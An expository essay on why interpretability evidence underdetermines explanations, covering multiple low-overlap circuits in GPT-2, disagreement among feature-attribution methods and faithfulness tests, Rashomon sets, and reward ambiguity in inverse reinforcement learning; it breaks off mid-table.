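Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for one circuit and then for another that is as different as possible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model often used to test interpretability methods. The paper mostly studies indirect object identification. Given "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the model should continue with "Jason". An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%.

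Their computation graph has about 32,500 edges. The nodes are the input, the output, the attention heads (which move information between words) and the MLP layers (which process each word's position separately). The search leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a switch, controlled by an adjustable number l. The function σ(l) turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping the edge. The search then adjusts all the switches together to make the following loss as small as possible:

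loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λₒ × overlap

The fidelity term is small when the chosen subgraph performs the task by itself, the sparsity term is small when the subgraph has few edges, and the completeness term is small when the rest of the network can't do the task without it. The λs weight the terms. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which sums σ(l) over the edges of a subgraph found earlier and divides by the number of edges in the whole graph. Reusing an old edge increases this term, so the search reuses one only if it lowers the other terms enough to offset the increase.

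With this penalty, the researchers found two subgraphs, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, that each scored 100% with every other edge set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appeared in at least one. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, pairs of subgraphs scored 91% to 100% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

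The search finds different subgraphs even without the penalty, although the penalty makes the differences larger. When the researchers ran the search twice without it, changing only the random starting point, the two subgraphs for the name task overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that this overlap is so far above chance that someone who ran the search only a few times might mistake it for stability.

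The two low-overlap subgraphs differ mostly in how their nodes are connected. They share 64.2% of their nodes, so they often use the same heads and layers. Connections seem hard to determine in other studies too. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on choosing between circuits, reports that counterfactual tests separated candidates better than observation or intervention alone but still could not determine the connections.

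Chen and colleagues also ran three other search methods on the name task, and each also produced different circuits. ACDC goes through the edges in order and removes those that make little difference. Changing the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, which doesn't matter to the model, changed the circuit. Edge Pruning gave more consistent results when its circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits then overlapped by 34.0%, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name. The stricter requirement ruled out some of the candidates, just as comparisons of fragments leave fewer possible reward functions than an optimal policy does.

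### The three-edge subgraph

Different circuits for the same task might still share a small essential core. Chen and colleagues looked for one by running their penalised search 20 times. Together the 20 subgraphs used 7,382 edges, more than a fifth of the graph, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone were enough to get more than 90% of the prompts right. By trying every smaller combination, the researchers found three edges that still scored 86.7%. These three edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

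Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, though removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they banned all three from the search, it found no subgraph that scored above 80% on the whole task. The search succeeded when they split the task into its two sentence patterns and looked for a circuit for each.

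But splitting the task also makes it easier. The right name is always the first mentioned in one pattern, as in the example with Jason, and always the second in the other. A subgraph that handles only one pattern could pick the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated. The full task rules out that shortcut. On it, the 20 subgraphs share a common core, and removing the three edges from them cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. Subgraphs that overlap by only a few per cent can therefore still depend heavily on the same edges.

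### Why different subgraphs might have the same effect

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that circuits with little overlap should be common. Their argument draws on superposition, the idea that networks represent many features as overlapping directions in the same space. Each component in a model like GPT-2 adds its output to a running total that later components read from. If the effects of the edges simply add up, each edge contributes a fixed list of numbers to the model's outputs, and a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.

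The next step uses the pigeonhole principle. If the possible output values are divided into small ranges, and there are more subgraphs of a given size than ranges, at least two subgraphs must fall in the same range and so have almost the same effect. With a larger surplus of subgraphs, some such pair must also have little overlap. Small differences in output don't matter as long as the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin.

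The theorem needs strong assumptions. The pigeonhole step shows only that two subgraphs agree with each other, so the proof has to assume that they also agree with the full model. It also assumes that the edges' effects are approximately additive, although removing one edge can change what later components do.

The counting argument is also weaker than it looks. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 13 removable edges each, so it has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ subgraphs. With just two ranges for each prompt, 156 prompts give 2¹⁵⁶ combinations of ranges, and the theorem no longer guarantees that any two subgraphs coincide. Coincidences may still be common, because the graph in the experiments has many more edges and similar prompts probably have similar effects. The argument makes the experimental results less surprising, but it doesn't establish them.

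Pythia-160M, another small language model, provides further evidence that the results are not peculiar to GPT-2. Across 20 penalised searches on the name task, the subgraphs shared only 39 of 11,470 edges. They were much less accurate than the GPT-2 subgraphs, averaging about 80%, and averages on the other tasks ranged from about 80% to 93%. Many of these subgraphs are therefore only rough substitutes for the model.

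### Backup components

A network can also contain a second route that it hardly uses until the first is damaged. Chen and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found such a route in GPT-2 while studying the same name task. Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Backup name movers stay largely inactive in normal use and take over when researchers ablate the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating whole layers and called it the hydra effect.

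This kind of self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a head raises the score of the right name by 3, and its backup adds 2.5 when the head is ablated. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 0.5, so the head looks unimportant. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) warns that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role, and tests every subset of a group of neurons instead.

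A backup is not a rival explanation of how the intact model works, because researchers can record activations during a normal run and see that the main heads are active and the backups largely are not. Chen and colleagues maintain that their subgraphs are different, because all of them are active during normal operation. But testing a subgraph by setting everything else to zero is a very large ablation. If a subgraph leaves out the main name movers, the test disables them and might activate the backups.

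### Does the intact model use these subgraphs?

A broader objection to the same test is that a search with 32,500 switches may assemble a computation that the intact model never performs, just as someone can produce almost any message by deleting words from a newspaper. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, acknowledges that a circuit can be highly faithful and still be an artefact of the score that the search was maximising.

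The three-edge subgraph is a good candidate for such an artefact. An attention head normally compares "queries" with "keys" to determine which words it copies "values" from. The three-edge path supplies only the values, so the names can't affect which words the head copies from, and it can only blend information from all the words in fixed proportions. The subgraph may still do well because every prompt mentions the wrong name twice and the right name once. Lowering the score of whichever name appears more often would usually give the right answer, but it would be a very crude version of what the full model can do.

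Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their larger subgraphs matter to the intact model. When they removed the first of the two low-overlap subgraphs from GPT-2, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. If the model normally ran the two as independent mechanisms, the second should have kept working.

The second subgraph may need some of the 96 edges that both subgraphs contain. Or it may work only when the rest of the network is inactive, because the remaining 30,000 or so edges otherwise overwhelm its effect. Neither possibility fits well with the idea that several complete mechanisms operate at once. The fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the search's completeness term favors edges whose removal makes the network fail at the task.

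*MechRL* proposes three checks on a circuit: whether it contains the components that people had already identified by hand, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random subgraph of the same size does worse. These can expose a meaningless circuit, but several different circuits can pass the last two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from several models. Each did better than 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges, and removing any one of them left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%. (The title gives the paper's view of whether the circuits really differ.)

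A more direct way to look for a second mechanism is to delete the first and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. In each of four models, it removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 (matching the full model would score 1) and reran the search on what was left. The best replacements scored close to zero. This is evidence against a second, separate circuit of similar size, at least one this search could find. It doesn't rule out circuits that overlap with the first, because the deleted edges may include a bottleneck that every route passes through.

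ACDC and Edge Pruning still found different circuits from run to run when they filled the removed edges with activations from other inputs, which disturbs the network less than zeros do. The idea that each task has one circuit therefore remains doubtful despite the objection. The type of ablation does affect how much the circuits differ. Across different orders of heads, ACDC's circuits had 29% of their combined edges in common when it used activations from other inputs and 4% when it used zeros. Chen and colleagues have shown that a subgraph's success in isolation does not make it the model's mechanism, but they have not shown that GPT-2 runs all of these subgraphs as separate mechanisms.

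### When a circuit is more likely to be unique

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trains many small networks on logical tasks to find out when equivalent circuits appear. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more of them, as Méloux and colleagues had found. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

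These two results are compatible because many circuits can share the same path through the network. Suppose a network computes its answer along one path and has ten idle connections that never affect the output. Including or leaving out each idle connection gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits with zero error, all containing the same path. A large count may therefore mean either that the network has many ways of doing the task or that it has one way and many unused connections.

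In language models, the ambiguity also varies from prompt to prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looks for groups of neurons that are sufficient for a model's answer. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This may be because many different groups can produce the small effect needed to settle a close decision, while few can produce a strong preference.

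Sparse training reduces the number of spare connections in a network, but it may not leave only one circuit per task. In the small logical networks, methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. (Training a sparse network is different from preferring the sparsest circuit in an ordinary one.) Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined language models trained to have few non-zero weights. As sparsity increased, the circuits for different phrasings of a task overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, to a similar extent. The increased overlap may therefore reflect the model reusing the same few neurons for many purposes, rather than progress towards one circuit per task.

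### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers may also get different circuits because their measurements are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes this noise from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Circuit searches usually score each edge by its effect on a set of prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. If the scores vary a lot between prompts, a slightly different set of prompts can change which edges are kept.

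The scores vary a lot. For GPT-2 small, the researchers calculated exact scores by patching each edge on each input, and the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its average score. A faster approximation, which most searches of large models rely on, often gave a standard deviation larger than the average. The researchers then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56.1% of their combined edges on average. The average was 79.9% when they paraphrased the prompts.

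Many of these circuits are not very faithful to the model, so not all of them are strict rivals. Those from the redrawn datasets gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs on average. Changing the search settings produced more evenly matched circuits. The researchers tried seven versions of the search on a small Llama model, where the task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Six of the circuits had nearly the same error, 19% or 20%, but they contained between 10 and 28 edges, and one shared only 8.6% of its edges with the most typical circuit.

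Better methods can remove some of this noise. Wu and colleagues score edges by following each activation more closely as the input changes gradually from one prompt to another. When they resampled the prompts, their circuits were at least as stable as the leading method's, and often more stable.

They could not remove the effect of rephrasing. In one experiment, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to match a verb to a singular or plural noun. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The figure for paraphrases in the earlier study may be higher partly because that study compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can blend several circuits into one.

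Different circuits for different templates can both be right if the model handles the two kinds of sentence differently. They undermine the assumption that everything people call "subject–verb agreement" is a single task for the model. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Mistaking two tasks for one can make an intervention backfire. In one case, they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model became more inclined to use singular verbs.

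How consistent a circuit looks also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, recur across examples of a task but also appear in unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. The large components may recur only because the model uses them for nearly everything.

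*Certified Circuits* (2026) makes a search very stable by repeatedly deleting random parts of the data used to find a circuit in an image classifier and keeping the parts of the circuit that persist. In 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 image categories, any two circuits for the same category overlapped by more than 95%. This deals with the noise in the search, but it doesn't show that only one circuit fits. A program that listed the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network and always returned the first would be perfectly stable, even though the other 84 fit just as well.

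## Why one model has several faithful explanations

People often ask why a model gave a particular output, such as a bank's model rejecting a loan application. This is a narrower question than which circuit carries out a whole task. A common answer is a *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature, such as income or length of credit history, by its contribution to the output. Even when we know the model's output for every input, several different attributions can be faithful, because "contribution" can mean several things.

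### One function, three sets of scores

The function x₁ AND x₂ outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. To explain why it outputs 1 at the input (1,1), we need to compare that input with a *baseline*, which stands for the features being absent. Here the baseline is (0,0), where the output is 0.

One method removes one feature at a time by resetting it to 0. Removing either x₁ or x₂ changes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. Another method starts at the baseline and adds one feature at a time by setting it to 1. Adding either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each scores 0.

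*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Starting from the baseline, we switch on the features one at a time and credit each with the change in output it causes. We average each feature's credit over all possible orders. If we switch on x₁ first, it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. If we switch on x₂ first, the credits are reversed, so each feature's average is 1/2.

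| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 1 | 1 | How much would the output fall without this feature? |
| Add one feature | 0 | 0 | How much would this feature raise the output by itself? |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is this feature's average share of the total change? |

All three sets of scores are correct, and all follow from the function's truth table. They therefore don't conflict, unlike the many logic-gate readings of one circuit, which place the same computation in different parts of the circuit.

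However, none of them describes the whole function. For x₁ OR x₂, with the same input and baseline, each feature scores 0 if we remove it and 1 if we add it, but the Shapley values are still 1/2 each. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether the model needs both features or just one.

Changing the baseline to (0,1) makes the three methods agree, but only by changing the comparison. With this baseline, x₂ already has its final value, and all three give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

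It is often unclear what removing a word should mean for a language model, since a blank or a zero may be unlike anything in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on text with masked words, so that it learns to represent "no information at this position". This gives removal a definite meaning, but the three methods would still disagree about a model that computes AND.

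### What faithfulness tests measure

A faithfulness test changes the input and compares the resulting change in output with what the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight such tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The tests differ in which changes they make, which responses they count as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results.

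Two of the tests apply to explanations that pick out the important features. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the output when we delete those features, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the fall when we keep only those features and delete the rest, so lower is better. In the AND example, picking out x₁, x₂ or both gives the best possible comprehensiveness, because deleting either feature or both takes the output from 1 to 0. Of these three explanations, only the pair passes the sufficiency test, and x₁ alone gets the worst possible result.

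The two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so using both doesn't always identify the better one. Suppose a model adds 4 to its output if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 3 if at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 7. Deleting x₁ lowers it by 4, while deleting x₃ has no effect, so x₁ is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But x₁ alone gives an output of 0 and x₃ alone gives 3, so x₃ is better by sufficiency.

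Another test, *infidelity*, predicts how far the output will fall by adding up the scores of the removed features, then averages the squared error over many removals. In the AND example, if the test removes only one feature at a time, scores of 1 and 1 give zero error. If it always removes both, any two scores that add up to 1 give zero error, such as 1/2 and 1/2 or 1 and 0. If removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both are equally likely, no scores give zero error, and the best are 2/3 each.

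*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree, because popular tests correlate only weakly. This is sensible, but the tests disagree not only because of measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what claim about the model the explanation expresses, and that an attribution or a list of features doesn't specify this by itself.

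### The disagreement problem

People mostly use a few standard methods. The *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. *LIME* fits a linear model to the outputs near the input, and *SHAP* estimates Shapley values.

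Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

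The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. The methods disagreed more about a network that classified news articles. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.

Some of this disagreement followed a pattern. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the plain gradient. This is what one would expect if the methods measure different things. A feature far from its baseline can have contributed a lot to the output even though changing it slightly now would make little difference.

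Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. This may make a new model easier to explain, but it doesn't help us choose among explanations of the old one.

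### What the impossibility theorems prove

A user may want to know what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large class of methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably answer such questions. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

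When a model has a single feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score. Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. One model outputs x. Another outputs 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

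A score of 0 can be just as misleading. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 by the time x reaches 1, the feature scores 0 even though the output is changing quickly at x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, so no rule based only on the score is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule correctly identifies at least 80% of cases of one behaviour, whatever the model, its guaranteed rate for the other can't exceed 20%, which is no better than guessing the first behaviour at random 80% of the time.

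The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models can behave one way near the input and another way farther away. Neural networks generally have this flexibility. The standard methods give the right answer for linear models, which lack it.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP will mislead anyone about a particular trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

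In the two models above, a score of 1 correctly measures the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't predict the effect of the next change to the input. To predict that effect, a user can run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features of a model whose output cannot change too steeply. The check would raise no false alarms and would catch over 90% of cases in which changing the features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%.

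In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the functions that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call an explanation that rules out some functions informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning its members are less able to fit random noise.

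By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not limit what the function does a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if we assume limits on how steep and curved the function can be, and SHAP becomes informative if we assume the tree is shallow. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

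### When several models fit the data

All the ambiguity so far concerns one fixed model. Ambiguity also arises when training could have produced many models that fit the data about equally well, because different models can have different explanations.

The Rashomon effect is when different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose average error is within some small amount of the best model's. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained such sets to predict a car's actions in real driving scenes and found that equally good models differed substantially in which features mattered.

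Explanations can disagree somewhat even when the data is simple. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a formula with four independent features and trained several accurate models on them. According to SHAP, a random forest relied slightly more on the share of their credit that people used than on missed payments, while a convolutional network did the reverse.

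Disagreement is harder to avoid when features are closely correlated. Suppose two measures of income are always equal in the data. One model may use only the first and another only the second, and both will be equally accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to every model, stay the same across models, and put one feature of each pair above the other. Any fixed order of the two measures is wrong for the model that relies more on the one ranked lower.

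Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which in this case would show a tie between the two measures. This is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know which features tend to predict an outcome, but not for an applicant whose bank uses just one of the models. If that model uses only the first measure, the tie is wrong for the applicant, and averaging over more models would not correct it.

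### Tests that overlook differences between models

Good explanations should help people tell the models in a Rashomon set apart, but some evaluation methods rate the same explanation highly for different models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two linear models that make similar predictions. One has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 for its two features, and the other has 0.5 and 0.3. A common evaluation method checks whether an explanation's feature scores have the same order and signs as the coefficients. Any explanation with two positive scores, the first larger than the second, gets a perfect grade for both models, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

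Rawal and colleagues propose that a test should be able to favour different explanations for different inputs, and for models that work differently. They add that it should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data. Their test, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the real examples most similar to the input on those features alone. If the model's outputs on these examples correctly predict its output on the input, the explanation scores well.

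One experiment tested AXE, a method for scoring explanations, on ten models built to hide discrimination. Each model based its decisions on race or gender when given real data, but on harmless features when given the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generates, so the resulting explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false ones in all ten cases. An older test, which measures how much the output changes when the supposedly important features change, failed in three cases. Another, which changes the supposedly unimportant features, failed in seven.

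AXE measures which features predict the model's output, but the model may not use all of those features. If two measures of income are always equal, AXE gives both the same score even when the model uses only one.

Ignoring unrealistic inputs can also hide differences between models. If (0,0) and (1,1) were the only realistic inputs, then x₁ AND x₂, x₁ OR x₂ and a model that copied x₁ would look identical. That may be acceptable to an auditor who only wants to know how a lender has treated its applicants, but less so to someone worried about what the model will do in unfamiliar situations.

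*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests whether differences between explanations match differences between models. If the explanations give two models different top features, each model should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons on housing data and 12% on wine data. In those cases, the expected difference in behaviour was missing 76% of the time for housing and 66% for wine. LIME almost always gave every model the same top feature, either because that feature was dominant or because LIME fails to detect differences between the models.

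These failures show that a difference between two SHAP explanations is weak evidence that the models respond differently to their top features. They do not prove that SHAP was wrong, because the test changes one feature at a time, while Shapley values average over changes to groups of features. As the AND example shows, scores can be correct for one kind of change and wrong for the other.

### When several explanations are acceptable

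A pragmatic response is to accept any explanation that serves its purpose instead of looking for a single right one. Li argues for keeping a set of explanations that are about equally useful for prediction and combining them. However, by "faithful" Li means true to the patterns in the data. An explanation can meet that standard and improve predictions without showing why a particular model rejected a particular person.

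Shanklin and colleagues still require an explanation to be accurate about the model, and use the explanation's purpose to decide what it should claim. They consider the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

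In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

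Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so both score 0 and the notice might mention neither. The notice should tell applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour using someone who only just qualified as the baseline. They do not think this purpose fully settles how to treat factors that act together.

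The pragmatic view works well when different people have different questions. A developer looking for features the model needs can use removal scores, while an accountant dividing up a total can use Shapley values. The view gives less protection to people who depend on an explanation that someone else chose. For example, a lender allowed to use any acceptable explanation could pick the one that is hardest to contest.

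Two explanations can each be faithful by their own tests and still suggest opposite actions to the same person. In the model whose output rises to 2 and then falls, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of +1 at x = 1, which suggests raising it. The gradient there is −2, which suggests lowering it. If the output is an applicant's chance of approval on some scale, raising x to 1.1 would reduce it from 1 to 0.8, so an applicant who followed the Integrated Gradients score would be worse off. Lowering x to 0.9 would increase the output to 1.2.

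The gradient can also be a poor guide. If the applicant lowered x all the way to 0.2, the output would be 0.8, which is worse than before. The bank could avoid both mistakes by running the model with the exact change the applicant is considering.

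## Choosing the simplest account

When several accounts fit the same evidence, people usually choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. To apply it to reward functions or circuits, researchers have to measure simplicity numerically, for example by counting non-zero rewards, edges in a circuit or the length of a computer program. A simple account is easier to work with, but it is more likely to be true only if the process that produced the agent tends to produce simple things.

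### Small and sparse rewards

Ng and Russell built a preference for small rewards into their early IRL algorithms. Their method adds up, across all states, the gap in value between the agent's action and the next-best action. It then subtracts a penalty for every unit of reward, positive or negative, and finds the reward function with the highest result.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three rooms. At each step it can go one room left or right, and it stays put if it walks into a wall. The agent always goes right. The discount factor is 0.9, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If the rewards from left to right are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the gaps in value between going right and going left add up to 3.42r₃ − 1.62r₂ − 1.8r₁ across the three rooms. Which reward function is chosen depends on the penalty.

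| Penalty per unit of reward | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.62 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 3.42 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell suggest raising the penalty until just before every reward becomes zero. Here that leaves a reward only in the right-hand room.

This is a sensible guess, but the behaviour doesn't favour it. An agent whose reward function also gives the middle room 0.5 would always go right too. If the right-hand room were locked, that agent would go to the middle room and stay there, while an agent with the sparse reward function would have no reason to go anywhere.

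The penalty also depends on how the reward function is written. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns (0, 0, 1) into (−1, −1, 0), which gives a negative reward in every room but the last. In a task that never ends, an agent behaves identically under both functions, but the penalty on the second is twice as large.

### Priors over reward functions

Bayesian IRL, which researchers have also used to audit language models, gives every reward function a probability instead of choosing one. The observer multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under that function. If two functions predict the same behaviour, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about scientific theories with identical predictions. One may start out less likely than the other, but no data will change their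 relative probability.

In the two-state example, the noisy agent presses "go" in A to reach B and "go" in B to reach a goal worth 1. The absolute values of the rewards add up to 1 for the true reward function and 4.8 for the shaped one. A Laplace prior, a common way to favour sparse rewards, makes a reward function exponentially less probable as this total grows. With a scale of 1, it makes the true function e^3.8, or about 45, times as likely as the shaped one. The ratio is still about 45 to 1 after a million observations. If the agent had the shaped reward function instead, the observer would be equally confident in the wrong function.

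A Gaussian prior, which penalises the squares of the rewards, favours a different function. This function gives 0.19 for "go" and −0.19 for "stop" in A, and 0.58 for "go" and −0.42 for "stop" in B. All four actions get nonzero rewards because squaring penalises one large reward more than several small ones of the same total size. To choose between these priors, the observer would need to know what kinds of reward function such agents tend to have.

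### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008. The observer records averages from the agent's behaviour, and the method picks the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches them. This distribution assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

For example, a commuter can take one of three roads, with tolls of 0, 1 and 2, and pays 0.5 on average. The commuter could reach that average by splitting trips evenly between the roads with tolls of 0 and 1, or by taking the free road three-quarters of the time and the road with a toll of 2 the rest. The maximum-entropy distribution gives probabilities of about 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% for tolls of 0, 1 and 2. Each extra unit of toll multiplies the probability by 0.43, as it would for a noisy commuter if each unit carried a reward of −0.83, the logarithm of 0.43.

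When each action has only one possible result, the method makes each trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Shaping adds the same amount to the total of every trajectory from a given start, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. In the two-state example, an agent starting in A can stop at once, press "go" and then "stop", or press "go" twice. The discounted totals are 0, 0 and 0.9 under both the true and the shaped rewards, so both predict these trajectories 22%, 22% and 55% of the time. Maximising entropy therefore selects a distribution over behaviour but does not identify the reward function behind it. If only one reward function seems to fit, that is because the observer allowed only certain features, such as tolls, to carry reward.

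### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These methods also assume a particular planner. An observer who expects only random errors will conclude that a person who makes the same mistake every time wants the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer cannot solve this problem by inferring the planner and the reward function together and choosing the simplest combination.

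The observer is assumed to know a person's policy π perfectly, in every situation. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because some planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Watching the person in more environments would not rule out any compatible pair, since each one already predicts everything the person would do.

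A helper who knew only this could not safely act on the person's behalf. Suppose the helper must press one of two buttons, and the person values one at 1 and the other at −1. Pressing the wrong button loses 2 compared with the right one. A helper who doesn't know which is which can do no better than toss a coin, which loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

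To apply Occam's razor, they measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then build three degenerate pairs, which fit the evidence perfectly but give no useful information about what the person wants.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π, ignoring the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and acts anyway |
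| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants only to do what they do |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates what they do and always picks the worst option |

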